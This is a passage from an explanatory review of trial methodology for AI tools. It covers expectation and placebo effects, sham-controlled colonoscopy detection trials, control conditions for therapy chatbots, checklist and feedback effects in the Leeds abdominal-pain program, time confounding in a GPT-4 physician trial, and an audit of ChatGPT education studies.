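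Rivalry and discouragement in the comparison group can also change the result. If the clinics without the assistant try harder after losing the draw and improve from 60% to 62%, the authority's 12-point gain shrinks to 10. If they become discouraged and fall to 57%, the gain grows to 15. The authority could look for either reaction by comparing these clinics' accuracy with their records from before the draw, or with the accuracy of similar clinics outside the trial.

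In *Social Interaction Threats*, Trochim suggests keeping the groups unaware of each other, for instance by taking them from different schools, but notes that it is hard to randomize people and then isolate them. Promising the comparison group the system later may soften their disappointment, but it also makes them a waiting-list group, which has its own problems.

### People who were told that an AI was helping

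Researchers can measure the effect of expectation separately by telling people that an AI is helping them when none is. Any difference from a condition in which people have no AI and are told so must then come from the description. Kosch and colleagues call this a *placebo study*. A *placebo-controlled study* instead compares a real system with a fake one to remove the effect of expectation. Kosch and colleagues searched a large library of computing research and found 27 relevant publications on placebos, only four of which used a placebo control.

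Their own two experiments used word puzzles. Participants had 45 seconds to put scrambled letters in order, and some believed that an AI was adjusting the difficulty to suit them, although it never changed. In the first experiment, with 255 people in the analysis, one group expected no adjustment, one expected the puzzles to respond to their errors, and one expected an AI to read their stress from a webcam. The error-based group had higher expectations of their performance than the group without a system, and still rated their performance higher afterwards. The group without a system solved 70.6% of the puzzles, the error-based group 71.1% and the webcam group 67.6%. Neither of the last two differed significantly from the group without a system.

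In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam system and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with the system and 21.1 without it, but solved about 24 in both conditions. Their forecast was about right for the "AI" condition and too low for the other. In such studies, belief in AI may therefore make people pessimistic about the comparison condition as well as optimistic about the treated one.

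Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected more from the system tended to do better with it (a correlation of 0.28 in the second experiment), which they take as partial support for an effect on performance. This support is weak because the description raised expectations without changing average scores. If expectations strongly affected scores, the average should have risen too. Practice could explain the correlation. People gave their forecasts just before each set of puzzles, so someone who did the "AI" set second could both expect more and do better because they had warmed up.

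Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, found a difference in performance. In each of 400 trials, participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and had to say which of two letters it was. For half of the trials, they read on the screen that an AI was adapting the pace to their stress, supposedly measured by electrodes on their fingers. The researchers analysed responses from 58 people, whose reactions took 604 milliseconds on average with the sham AI and 611 without it. Accuracy was 90.07% and 89.35%, respectively.

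These differences are very small. Practice made people 23 milliseconds faster between the first and second half of the experiment, about three times the effect of the sham AI. Using a model of how people gather evidence before they decide, Kloft and colleagues concluded that participants took in information faster when they thought the AI was on. Yet the advantage was about the same in people who said afterwards that they had not believed in the AI. This counts against an explanation based on belief, though only 10 of the 64 participants were outright disbelievers, and people may not report their beliefs accurately.

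The researchers told about half of the participants that the system was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. These participants still expected to do better with it, which is the more useful finding for evaluators. In an online follow-up with 90 people, all of whom read the negative description, one group had to answer questions about it correctly before going on. This group no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but still expected to be faster and to do better overall. Some of the optimism in the main experiment may therefore have come from people who skimmed the description. Even so, a modest description of the system in the consent form will not be enough to bring expectations down to neutral.

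A third study, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), used a task with less room for interpretation. In it, 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. In one condition they thought that machine learning was smoothing the cursor's path, and in another that it was also using signals from a sensor under their left hand. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. A combined measure of speed and accuracy barely changed, from 5.54 bits per second without the supposed AI to 5.57 and 5.60 with it, and errors, workload and usability did not differ significantly. In interviews, students nevertheless described the "AI" mouse as smoother and faster, and nobody suspected a trick. With 28 people, the experiment could not have detected an effect as small as the one Kloft and colleagues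 report.

| Experiment | People analysed | Expectation | Performance with sham AI, and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles, separate groups | 255 | Higher for one of two sham systems | 71.1% and 67.6% solved; 70.6% |
| Word puzzles, same people | 75 | Higher | 61.2% solved; 60.8% |
| Letters | 64 (58 for performance) | Higher, even after a negative description | 604 ms; 611 ms |
| Mouse | 28 | Higher | 5.57 and 5.60 bits/s; 5.54 |

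Expectation changes what people predict and sometimes how they rate themselves afterwards, but it changed their performance on these tasks by at most about 1%. Kosch and colleagues point to a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of 130 medical studies. An AI trial that relies on users' own ratings is therefore much more vulnerable to expectation effects than one that counts correct diagnoses.

The 1% is not a safe estimate for a trial that lasts months, because motivation can make little difference to half an hour of clicking on targets. A programmer or doctor who believes in a tool may persist with a problem they would otherwise have dropped, which nobody in these experiments had the chance to do.

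### A sham system for colonoscopy

A *sham system* looks like the real AI system but lacks the part that is supposed to work. With one, an evaluator can split the gain of an openly used system in two:

real system − no system = (real system − sham) + (sham − no system)

The first bracket is the contribution of the working part, and the second is the combined effect of expectation, attention and novelty. If clinics score 60% with no assistant, 61% with a sham assistant and 64% with the real one, then 3 of the 4 points come from the real assistant's advice. This comparison requires a harmless sham. A sham that gave bad diagnostic suggestions could lower its users' score to 58%, and the real assistant would then appear to contribute 6 points.

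The best-known example in medical AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the video and alerts the doctor to possible growths. The alerts normally appear on the doctor's screen, so everyone knows whether the software is on. In *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) avoided this at a hospital in Sichuan, China, by showing the output on a second monitor that only an observer could see. The observer reported the alerts to the doctor. The trial randomly assigned patients to the real system or a sham one, and neither doctor nor patient knew which was in use.

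The doctors found at least one adenoma in 165 of 484 patients (34%) with the real system and in 132 of 478 (28%) with the sham. The odds ratio was 1.36 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79). Both groups had an observer and heard alerts, so neither observation nor the presence of a system can easily explain the difference. The growths that the doctor missed at first but the system detected were mostly small and flat, the same colour as their surroundings, and partly hidden behind folds or at the edge of the image. One would expect software that continuously analyses the whole image to help with growths like these.

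The blinding has some weak points. A doctor who hears several useful alerts may guess that the system is real, and false alarms from a sham may distract people. The procedure also changed the treatment, since a person relayed the alerts that doctors would normally see for themselves.

AusDoc's *AI beats gastroenterologists in adenoma detection* notes that the same system had already been tested in an open trial. Doctors in that trial found adenomas in 29.1% of patients with the system and 20.3% without it, a ratio of 1.43, compared with 1.23 in the blinded trial. Expectation may explain the difference, but the patients and hospital sites also differed, and a gap of this size between two trials would arise by chance about three times in ten. The researchers in the open trial had worried about a "competitive spirit" in doctors who knew they were being watched with the system on. As a rough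 check on attentiveness, they compared how long doctors spent examining the bowel. Excluding the time for taking tissue samples, doctors spent 6.18 minutes with the system and 6.07 without it, which gives no sign of much extra care.

Later open trials are more informative because there are so many. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a meta-analysis of 44 trials from 2024, in which the detection rate rose from 36.7% to 44.7%, a ratio of 1.21. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combines 48 trials with 38,986 patients and reports ratios of 1.15, 1.18 and 1.26 for the three systems with the firmest evidence. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026) reports ratios between 1.02 and 1.36 for individual systems in randomized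 trials. It describes the studies as unblinded and raises the Hawthorne effect as a concern.

The open trials do not show clearly larger gains than the trial with a sham, whose figure of 1.23 lies in the middle of the range. They should if expectation and observation produced much of the gain in open trials. Some open trials found hardly any gain, even though the doctors knew when the software was on. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, with experienced doctors at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, the rates were 38.4% with the software and 37.7% without. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, they were 34.5% and 32.9%.

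This is reassuring about colonoscopy software, but it rests on one blinded trial with a wide confidence interval, so there could still be an expectation effect of a few percentage points. Knowing that the software is on might also make doctors less careful. MDedge's *AI-based CADe outperforms high-definition white light colonoscopy* covers another unblinded trial, whose researchers accept that being observed and relying too much on the software could have biased their result in either direction.

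### Chatbots for mental health

Expectation and attention matter most when the outcome is how people say they feel. In 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published a randomized trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot that holds therapeutic conversations. The 210 participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list.

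Judging by the waiting-list group, more than two fifths of the Therabot group's improvement would probably have happened anyway. The remaining 3.5 points are the effect of everything that only the Therabot group had. This includes the therapeutic techniques, but also regular conversation with something that responds kindly, reminders to log in, the hope that comes with starting a treatment, and knowing that clinicians were monitoring the messages.

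Waiting may also do some harm, because people who have been promised treatment next month have a reason to put off other steps, such as seeing a doctor or taking up exercise. In 2014, Toshi Furukawa and colleagues compared the control conditions in trials of psychotherapy for depression and found that patients on waiting lists were less likely to improve than patients who were neither treated nor promised treatment. If the same is true in trials of chatbots, comparing them with a waiting list makes them look more effective than they are.

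An *attention-matched control* gives the comparison group the same amount of contact without the ingredient under test. For a therapy chatbot, the control could be another chatbot that is just as friendly and sends as many reminders but talks about everyday matters. The comparison then tests whether the therapeutic content adds anything to the benefit of having a chatbot to talk to. If the control chatbot lowered the depression score by 4.5 points, an effect of 3.5 points against the waiting list would shrink to 1.6, even though the therapy chatbot's users had improved by the same 6.1 points in both comparisons.

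He, Yang and colleagues came close to this design in 2022. They gave 148 students with depressive symptoms a therapy chatbot, a general-purpose chatbot or an electronic book about depression for a week. Depression scores were then about half a standard deviation lower with the therapy chatbot than with either alternative. So a chatbot's content can have an effect beyond that of conversation itself, at least for a week. The therapy chatbot did not use today's language models. General-purpose chatbots are also much more engaging in 2026 than they were in 2022, so it would be harder for a therapy chatbot to outperform one today.

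A book is a weaker control because it is not interactive, but it can still change a study's conclusion. In a 2017 trial of the chatbot Woebot with 70 students, depression fell only in the chatbot group, whereas anxiety fell both in that group and in the group given an electronic book. If the control group had been on a waiting list instead, the researchers might well have credited the chatbot with both reductions.

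Trials of smartphone apps for depression suggest how much the choice of control can matter. Joseph Firth and colleagues pooled 18 of these trials in 2017 and found a standardised effect of 0.56 against inactive controls, such as waiting lists, and 0.22 against active ones. Differences in apps and patients may explain part of the gap, because no trial in the comparison randomised people between the two kinds of control. Still, an effect found against a waiting list would probably be much smaller against a comparator that gives equal contact.

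An attention-matched control can also remove some of the benefit an evaluation should count. Psychotherapists have long debated how much of therapy's effect comes from its techniques and how much from the relationship. If conversation is part of what makes a chatbot useful, subtracting it as "attention" will understate the chatbot's value to someone who would otherwise have nobody to talk to. A health service with a six-month queue for therapy can reasonably compare a chatbot with waiting, but a company that says its therapeutic method works needs to compare it with a chatbot that gives users the same attention without the method.

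### What can still be blinded

The colonoscopy trick worked because the software gave only one kind of message, which another person could give instead. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that it is often infeasible to blind participants in studies of language models, because the interaction is explicit and conversational and participants do most of the task through it. Participants know when they are using a chatbot, and they would notice within minutes if a sham one held a sensible conversation but gave no useful help.

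Partial blinding is possible, and Paskov and colleagues' interviewees mention blinding outcome assessors and data analysts. An analyst can work with groups labelled A and B until the main analysis is finished. Neither measure changes what participants believe while they work. When the outcome is a questionnaire about mood or confidence, the participant is also the assessor, so the assessor can't be blinded.

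Participants can sometimes be blind to the comparison even though they know they are using AI. If both groups have a chatbot and only one version contains the medical database or therapeutic method under test, participants don't need to know which version they have. This design isolates the effect of the component that differs, but it doesn't estimate the effect of using AI rather than not using it. Studies of persuasion can go further and label an AI partner as human.

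Where none of this is possible, researchers can at least measure expectations. They should ask after people learn which group they are in but before they start work, because people who haven't been assigned yet don't know which group to base their answers on. If the treated group expects far more than the comparison group and the outcome is a self-rating, researchers should be suspicious of the result. Adjusting the result statistically for expectations is less safe, because people who expect more may differ in other ways, such as skill with the tool.

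### Is expectation a confound or part of the product?

Paskov and colleagues report that, because blinding has limits, researchers must choose whether to treat behaviour driven by expectation as a confound to minimise or as an integral feature of realistic AI use. People outside a study also have beliefs about AI, and those who use ChatGPT know what it is.

Claims about what a particular model can do need to exclude the effects of people's expectations. In the sham experiments, the word "AI" raised expectations even though there was no system, so those expectations can hardly reflect the quality of any one model. Comparisons between studies that introduced their systems differently also need to exclude these effects.

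A claim about what will happen when an organisation adopts a system can include the effect of expectation if that expectation will also be present in ordinary use. The same condition applies to training and context in a pragmatic trial. Expectation may not carry over, because a hospital's staff may be more sceptical than volunteers who signed up for an AI study. In both of Kosch and colleagues' experiments, people rated their performance lower after the puzzles than they had predicted, with or without the supposed AI, so a single-session trial may take place when enthusiasm is near its peak. An evaluator who wants to count expectation as part of the product should run the trial long enough for users to find out how good the product is.

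Studies of misuse need both views. Suppose novices with a chatbot get further with a dangerous laboratory procedure partly because they expect it to help and so don't give up. Their persistence matters to a government assessing the danger, whatever caused it. It matters much less to a company deciding whether to release one more model, because the same novices could draw the same confidence from any chatbot already on the market. When the company compares its new model with an existing one, it should tell both groups the same thing about what they are using.

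## Forms, feedback, time and interface in trials of decision aids

An assistant can improve diagnosis even if nobody reads its suggestions. Suppose a doctor using the health authority's assistant must first enter the patient's symptoms in a fixed order. One box is for whether the pain has moved. She realises she never asked, goes back to the patient, and gets an answer that points to appendicitis. While the suggestions load, she rereads her notes and changes her mind about something else. At the end of the month, the software lists her incorrect diagnoses, and she sees that she keeps missing gallstones.

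These changes come with the software, so they would remain even if the authority gave every clinic the same training, case reviews and attention. In the clinic example, the assistant alone raised accuracy from 60% to 64%. If a paper form with the same boxes would have raised it to 63%, the suggestions account for only 1 of those 4 percentage points.

### Names for the effects

Much of the vocabulary for these effects comes from Jeremy Wyatt, David Spiegelhalter and Charles Friedman, who wrote about evaluating medical expert systems in the 1990s. The *checklist effect* is the improvement that comes from recording a patient's details fully and in order. The *feedback effect* is the improvement that comes from finding out how one's earlier decisions turned out. *Second-look bias* arises when people answer a case, consult the system and answer again, because a second attempt may be better than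 the first even without help. Friedman and Wyatt also describe a *data completeness effect*, which distorts the measurement of outcomes instead of the decisions. If the system records the outcomes, the treated group has fuller records and may show more complications only because more were recorded.

Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, note that a paper checklist alone can improve diagnostic decisions by 10%. *Prognostic models*, a commentary on tools that predict patient outcomes, lists this checklist effect, the Hawthorne effect and contamination as biases that a trial's design should eliminate.

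### The abdominal pain program

The fullest evidence on these effects concerns a 1970s program for diagnosing sudden abdominal pain. Doctors have to decide quickly whether a patient with such pain needs surgery, because an appendix may burst while they wait, but operating too readily means removing healthy appendices. About half of the patients who reach a British hospital with this pain have no identifiable serious cause, and about a quarter have appendicitis.

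In Leeds, the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues wrote a program that estimated the probability of each disease from the patient's symptoms and signs. It used Bayes' theorem:

P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

For each disease, the program multiplied how common the disease was by how often earlier patients with it had each finding. In an invented example, 25% of patients have appendicitis and 50% have pain with no serious cause. Pain that moves to the lower right occurs in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the products are 0.15 and 0.05. A patient with this symptom is three times as likely to have appendicitis as pain with no serious cause, although the latter is twice as common overall.

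In an early trial with 552 patients, the program was right in 91.5% of cases and the most senior doctor to see each patient in 81.2%. But the doctors also improved during the trial. The share of appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and needless operations became much rarer. After the trial closed in August 1972, both rates moved back towards their earlier levels. De Dombal and his colleagues suggested that the doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of preparing information for a computer. The relapse fits that explanation, since the feedback and the discipline ended with the trial. But the attention and every other part of the trial ended then too, so the relapse doesn't show which of them had helped the doctors.

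*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a test of the program in eight English hospitals with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The researchers compared a baseline period with a test period after the computers arrived. The first doctor to see the patient diagnosed 45.6% of cases correctly in the baseline period and 65.3% in the test period. The share of inflamed appendices that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.34).

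Along with the computers, the hospitals received a structured form for doctors to record each case, and some doctors got feedback on their performance. Several hospitals had a project assistant who followed up patients and reported the results of treatment. Assistants also ran the program in 2,298 of the 5,749 cases in which doctors obtained its output.

### Which part of the package did the work

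To find out what each part contributed, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors in four of the hospitals into groups that had forms alone, forms and a computer, forms and feedback, or all three. Accuracy rose from 45.7% at baseline to 56.7% with forms alone and 64.8% with forms and a computer. With all three, every hospital averaged at least 68%. About half of the gain therefore came with the paper form. They write that it would be "facile" to credit the computer with the whole improvement, because the package also motivated inexperienced doctors to do the work correctly.

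Some of the improvement may have come from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. The researchers counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients for whom the first doctor recorded no diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. At baseline, doctors were right about 53% of the time when they recorded one (45.6 out of 86). If the newly recorded diagnoses were right equally often, they added about 6 percentage points to accuracy, nearly a third of the overall rise. Whether this counts as better diagnosis depends on whether the doctors who recorded nothing already had a diagnosis in mind.

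The figure for forms alone is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from a comparison with an earlier period and doctors in the test period knew they were being studied. Adams and colleagues believe that staggered starting dates in these four hospitals corrected for this, but they do not explain how. The comparison between forms alone and forms with a computer is more reliable because both groups were in the study at the same time, although the paper does not describe random assignment. Liu and colleagues object that the eight hospitals used different protocols and designs, so Adams and colleagues had in effect pooled eight separate studies.

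In 1992, Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter published a trial that dealt with some of these problems. It randomly assigned 40 doctors, who saw 5,193 patients, to four groups. One group had no aid, one had forms, one had forms and the Leeds program, and one had both of these and monthly feedback meetings. Liu and colleagues recalculated its results:

| What the doctors had | Initial diagnosis correct (1986 study) | Appendicitis recognised (1992 trial) | Patients admitted (1992 trial) | Doctors and patients (1992 trial) |
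|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 45.7% | 28.4% | 42.8% | 12; 1,610 |
| Forms | 56.7% | 42.4% | 38.2% | 8; 1,598 |
| Forms and computer | 64.8% | 47.9% | 38.5% | 12; 986 |
| Forms, computer and feedback | 68% or more | 45.6% | 34.2% | 8; 999 |

Admissions fell by 4.6 percentage points with forms, did not fall further with the computer, and fell by another 4.3 points with feedback. The differences in admissions between the four groups were significant (p < 0.001). In this trial, the forms and monthly feedback meetings produced the whole reduction. If the trial had compared only the first group with the last, all of it would have looked like an effect of "computer-aided diagnosis".

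The results for appendicitis are less clear. Recognition rose by 14 points with forms and by another 5.5 with the computer, but only 324 patients in the trial had appendicitis. Liu and colleagues give two p-values for the differences among the groups, 0.035 in the text and 0.07 in the table. The margin of error on the computer's 5.5 points is about 15 points either way, even before allowing for differences between doctors. Overall accuracy would have hidden any improvement, because doctors in every group were right about whether a patient had appendicitis in roughly 92–94% of cases, mostly by ruling it out. The groups did not differ significantly in burst appendices or needless operations.

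The trial provides stronger evidence that the forms work than that the program does not. Doctors who had the computer used it in half of the eligible cases, and its output was ready before they made a diagnosis in only 39%. The program could not have changed many admissions when doctors usually got its output too late or not at all. In the 1986 study, doctors obtained the program's output in about three quarters of the cases where the researchers had encouraged them to use it, which may be one reason the computer seemed to contribute more there.

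Reviewers disagree about whether the 1992 study was randomised. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues, 2019) lists it as a non-randomised crossover study. Liu and colleagues, who discuss the design in much more detail, say that doctors were randomly allocated. Wellwood was also one of their co-authors, so they had good access to the facts but were less independent.

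### Whether the advice was any good

If a program is less accurate than its users, its advice seems unlikely to explain their improvement. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested an abdominal pain program and an amended version of it on 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals. The original was right in 48–59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and the amended version in 56–62%. The hospitals' own doctors were right in 65%. In a review from the same year, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton attributes much of the benefit of such systems to structured data collection and some to feedback, and recommends that future work concentrate on these instead of the computer.

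Sutton's figures weaken the case for the program but don't rule out a benefit, because a less accurate adviser can still help if it makes different mistakes from the doctor's. Suppose doctors are wrong in 35% of cases and the program is right in a third of those. If doctors switched to the program's diagnosis in exactly those cases, their accuracy would rise by almost 12 percentage points. Real doctors would gain less, and would sometimes drop a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, but a gain like the 8 points in the 1986 study is possible.

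Estimates of the program's accuracy also depended on who made them. Liu and colleagues found that developers who tested their own abdominal pain tools reported a diagnostic odds ratio, a combined measure of accuracy, about three times as high as independent evaluators did. They also estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer, under assumptions that included equipment prices at the time.

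Staff sometimes lost interest in the program. In one hospital, their use of it fell from 64% of cases to 10%. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that seven health districts in north-west England introduced the program in 1987, and only two still used it routinely after a year.

A paper form does not always work as well as a computer aid. Abimanyi-Ochom and colleagues include two small psychiatry trials that gave the comparison group a paper version of the task. In one, with 78 participants, computer reminders led staff to follow a guideline on screening for mood disorders more often than a paper checklist did. In the other, with 63, computer support and paper led to similar diagnoses. Forms also do not always improve diagnosis. A Swedish hospital used a structured schedule to record 3,073 patients with abdominal pain between 1997 and 2000. The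 first diagnosis was right in 54% of these cases, compared with 58% of 790 patients in 1996. An evaluator therefore can't subtract a standard checklist effect from a result and has to give the comparison group the form.

Modern assistants often have no form to fill in, but they can have a similar effect. To consult a chatbot about a patient, a doctor has to describe the case in writing and may notice a gap or contradiction while doing so. A comparison group could write the same summary, as if for a colleague, before making a diagnosis.

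### A second look at the same case

In the Isabel study, clinicians revised their decisions after reading the system's suggestions. Some of the rise in their scores could have come from reconsidering the case, which clinicians can do without Isabel.

One solution is to have participants answer the case, review their answer without help and answer again, and only then consult the system. If the average score goes from 60 to 62 and then to 65, the unaided review added 2 points and the system added at most 3, because participants also reconsider the case when they consult the system, though this second review probably helps less than the first. Alternatively, researchers can randomly assign participants to see either the system's suggestions or only a message asking them to reconsider.

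An evaluator might argue that the second look is part of the product's effect, since busy doctors would not reconsider without some reason to. That argument depends on doctors opening the system. In the earlier experiment, everybody took a second look at every case. When junior doctors at paediatric units could consult Isabel about real patients, they tried to do so in only 595 of 8,995 assessments, about 7%. A mandatory pop-up would bring use in practice closer to the level in the experiment, but a simple "Are you sure?" pop-up might achieve some of the same benefit for much less money.

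### Time per case

A second look takes time, and so does typing a question and reading the answer. In the trial of management decisions mentioned earlier, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 physicians to conventional resources with or without GPT-4. The physicians answered questions about what to do next in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent 119 seconds longer on each case (17 to 221).

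The extra two minutes could have raised the scores in several ways. The physicians may have thought for longer about each decision. They may have written longer answers, which can earn more marks when graders award points for each item mentioned. They may also have spent the time reading good advice, and only this explanation depends on the accuracy of GPT-4's medical advice.

Another result suggests that the advice was good enough to account for the gain. GPT-4 working alone, without any extra effort from physicians, scored about as well as the physicians who used it (0.9 points higher; interval for physicians minus model, −9.0 to 7.2). This doesn't prove that physicians improved by taking its advice, since they could have ignored it and still benefited from the extra time. But for time to explain the whole 6.5 points, each extra minute would have to add more than 3 points, which seems a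 lot for physicians who could already take longer.

### Why adjusting for time does not settle the matter

A natural response is to put time into the statistical model and see whether the effect of GPT-4 survives. The trouble is that access to GPT-4 itself changes how long people take. Suppose that

time = t₀ + 2 × S

score = a + 3 × S + 1 × time

where S is 1 for physicians with the system and 0 for the others, and time is in minutes. The system raises the score by 3 points directly and by another 2 through the two extra minutes, for a total of 5. An analysis that adjusts for time reports 3. If the physicians spent those minutes checking the system's suggestions against the case, the missing 2 points are a real benefit of having it, and the adjustment has removed them. If they spent the time on thinking that they could have done without the system, an evaluator might want to remove them.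 The adjustment treats both cases alike.

A worse problem arises because the physicians choose how long to take. Suppose half are careful and would score 70, while the rest are hasty and would score 50. Without the system, the careful ones take ten minutes per case and the hasty ones six. The system is useless, but operating it makes everybody take ten minutes. Physicians with the system and physicians without it both average 60, so the plain comparison correctly gives an effect of zero.

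Adjusting for time gives the wrong result. Everyone in the treated group took ten minutes, and their average is 60. In the comparison group, only the careful physicians took that long, and their average is 70. The system therefore appears to lower scores by 10 points. If the slow physicians were instead the weak ones, who struggled with each case, the same analysis would make a useless system appear to raise scores by 10 points. Randomization made the two whole groups comparable, but not the subsets who took ten minutes. Statisticians call this *collider bias*, because the system and the physician's habits both influence time.

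Adjusting for carefulness as well would solve the problem if researchers could fully measure it and everything else that affects both time and scores, but they rarely can. They can safely adjust for measures taken before the trial, such as each physician's usual speed on practice cases, and doing so makes the estimate more precise. It doesn't resolve the question about time, however, because those measures don't include the minutes that the system added.

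To find out how much the time spent on each case contributes to the result, a researcher has to control that time by design. Both groups could, for example, spend exactly ten minutes on each case. An upper limit alone is not enough, because people can still finish early. With the time fixed, the difference between the groups is the effect of the system at ten minutes, which may not be the effect at five. A short time puts a system that takes time to use at a disadvantage, while a long one leaves some of the comparison group with nothing to do.

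The plain comparison is still the right one for a hospital that wants to know what will happen if it gives physicians GPT-4 and lets them work at their own pace. The hospital should also account for the extra time. Two more minutes for each of 20 patients is 40 minutes a day, and physicians on a busy ward might not spend that time.

### Matching the screen and logging the effort

Time is easy to record, but interface differences are harder to describe. The treated group may have a well-designed page with the patient's history beside the answer boxes, while the comparison group may have to switch between a document and a browser. The better layout could improve the treated group's answers even without the AI.

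*The Problem of Evaluation* is an account of how researchers at Stanford tested MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics. It describes how hard it was to separate users' dislike of a computer terminal from their opinion of the dialogue or the advice. It suggests evaluating in stages, with experts judging the advice on paper before users try the program. If users then reject a program whose advice the experts approved, the likely reason is the interface or some other human factor.

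Presentation affected the experts too. In the first two MYCIN studies, the experts knew they were rating a computer and approved of about 75% of its advice, which the researchers found disappointing. In the first study, they seemed to apply different and perhaps stricter standards than they would to a human consultant. In the third study, experts rated recommendations from MYCIN and from Stanford doctors without knowing which were which. Under these conditions, 75% approval was better than Stanford's faculty generally achieved.

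An interface can also affect how often people use a system. Liu and colleagues describe another program for abdominal pain, which emergency doctors first reached through a terminal connected by telephone to a mainframe. It took six minutes per case, and they used it for 15% of patients. Nine years later, after the developers had moved it to a personal computer and made it easier to use, it took two minutes per case and doctors used it for 44% of patients. The two studies involved different doctors, so the interface may not explain the whole difference. But if each use helped equally, the average benefit per patient would have roughly tripled with no improvement in the program's medical knowledge.

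*Interface equivalence* means that both groups work on the same screen, apart from the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes showing the comparison group a placeholder where the AI's output would be. In the authority's clinics, the comparison group could have the same symptom form and layout, with a box for the doctor's own notes in place of the suggestions. Unlike a sham system, a placeholder need not deceive anyone, so it equalises the layout but not people's expectations.

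The guidelines also propose that researchers log effort in both groups. A log could include active minutes, searches, pages opened and changes to the answer. If the treated group scored higher after about the same amount of work, extra effort becomes a less likely explanation. If it worked much harder, the result may depend on that extra effort. The main analysis should not adjust for effort, because doing so raises the same problem as adjusting for time. The log can also mislead when AI changes the kind of work people do. Ten minutes of checking a chatbot's answer and ten minutes of searching a medical database look identical in a record of minutes, though one may be much more tiring.

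### What matching costs

Each element researchers give the comparison group makes it less like an ordinary clinic. In the 1986 study, the computer added about 8 points to the accuracy of doctors who already had forms. A hospital without forms that bought the whole package might gain 19 points or more, but a perfectly matched trial would not have measured that larger gain. Placeholders can also make the comparison group do worse than usual, which would make the AI look better. An empty panel may annoy people or remind them that they didn't get the AI, and a compulsory form may slow down experienced doctors who would normally skip half of it.

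Matching can also remove part of the system's effect from the comparison. The Leeds program used 36 items of information, which the form made doctors collect. Choosing those items took medical research, so a doctor with only the paper form has some of the knowledge behind the program. A chatbot's interface is even harder to separate from its advice, because the follow-up questions the chatbot generates are also a kind of checklist. An evaluator who gives those questions to the comparison group is testing only the chatbot's answers.

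A hospital deciding whether to buy a decision aid would learn more from a trial with three groups than from one with two groups that differ only in the AI. The first group would work as it does now, the second would use the system's form and layout without the AI, and the third would use the complete system. The difference in results between the first and third groups is what the hospital can expect from buying the system. Comparing the first and second groups shows how much of that improvement it could get from a redesigned form alone.

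## Teaching method and study time in trials of AI tutors

In a hypothetical school trial, one class practises fractions with ChatGPT, which corrects each mistake at once. Another class does the same exercises from a book and gets them back, marked, a week later. If the first class does better on the test, the reason may be ChatGPT, or it may be the quick feedback, which an answer sheet could also have provided. The first class may also have practised for longer.

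### Media and methods

Education researchers were debating this problem long before ChatGPT. In 1983 Richard Clark argued that media do not cause learning, and that when pupils learn more from a new medium, it is usually because the teaching method or content also changed. Robert Kozma replied in 1991 that each medium has capabilities that can improve learning when a teacher combines them with a suitable method. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) note in *Color Me Confounded* that both men wanted more rigorous studies.

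Suppose each pupil in one class can question an AI tutor, and each pupil in another can question a human tutor who uses the same method for the same number of hours. Clark would expect the two classes to learn about equally. Kozma would allow for a difference, perhaps because pupils will ask a machine questions they would be embarrassed to ask a person. If the second class instead had one teacher for thirty pupils, both would accept that the AI class could do better. Kozma would attribute the gain to the AI tutor, for making thirty individual conversations possible at once, while Clark would attribute it to the conversations and expect the same gain from any other way of providing them.

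In an experiment that Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari published in 2024, students learned as much from mathematics help written by ChatGPT as from help written by human tutors, which fits Clark's prediction. But ChatGPT can write such help for any exercise in seconds, and this may matter more to a school that cannot afford human tutors than which of the two men was right.

### An audit of ChatGPT studies

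Lawson and colleagues examined the studies behind two meta-analyses. Deng and colleagues (2025) pooled 62 studies and reported a standardised effect of 0.70 for ChatGPT. Wang and Fan (2025) pooled 51 and reported 0.87 for learning performance. At face value, these figures would mean that ChatGPT is more effective than intelligent tutoring systems, which developers build solely for teaching.

For each comparison between a ChatGPT group and a control group, the coders checked three things:

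| Control | When the coders considered the groups matched | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching method | Both groups got the same general kind of help, such as feedback | Only the ChatGPT group has any help with the problems |
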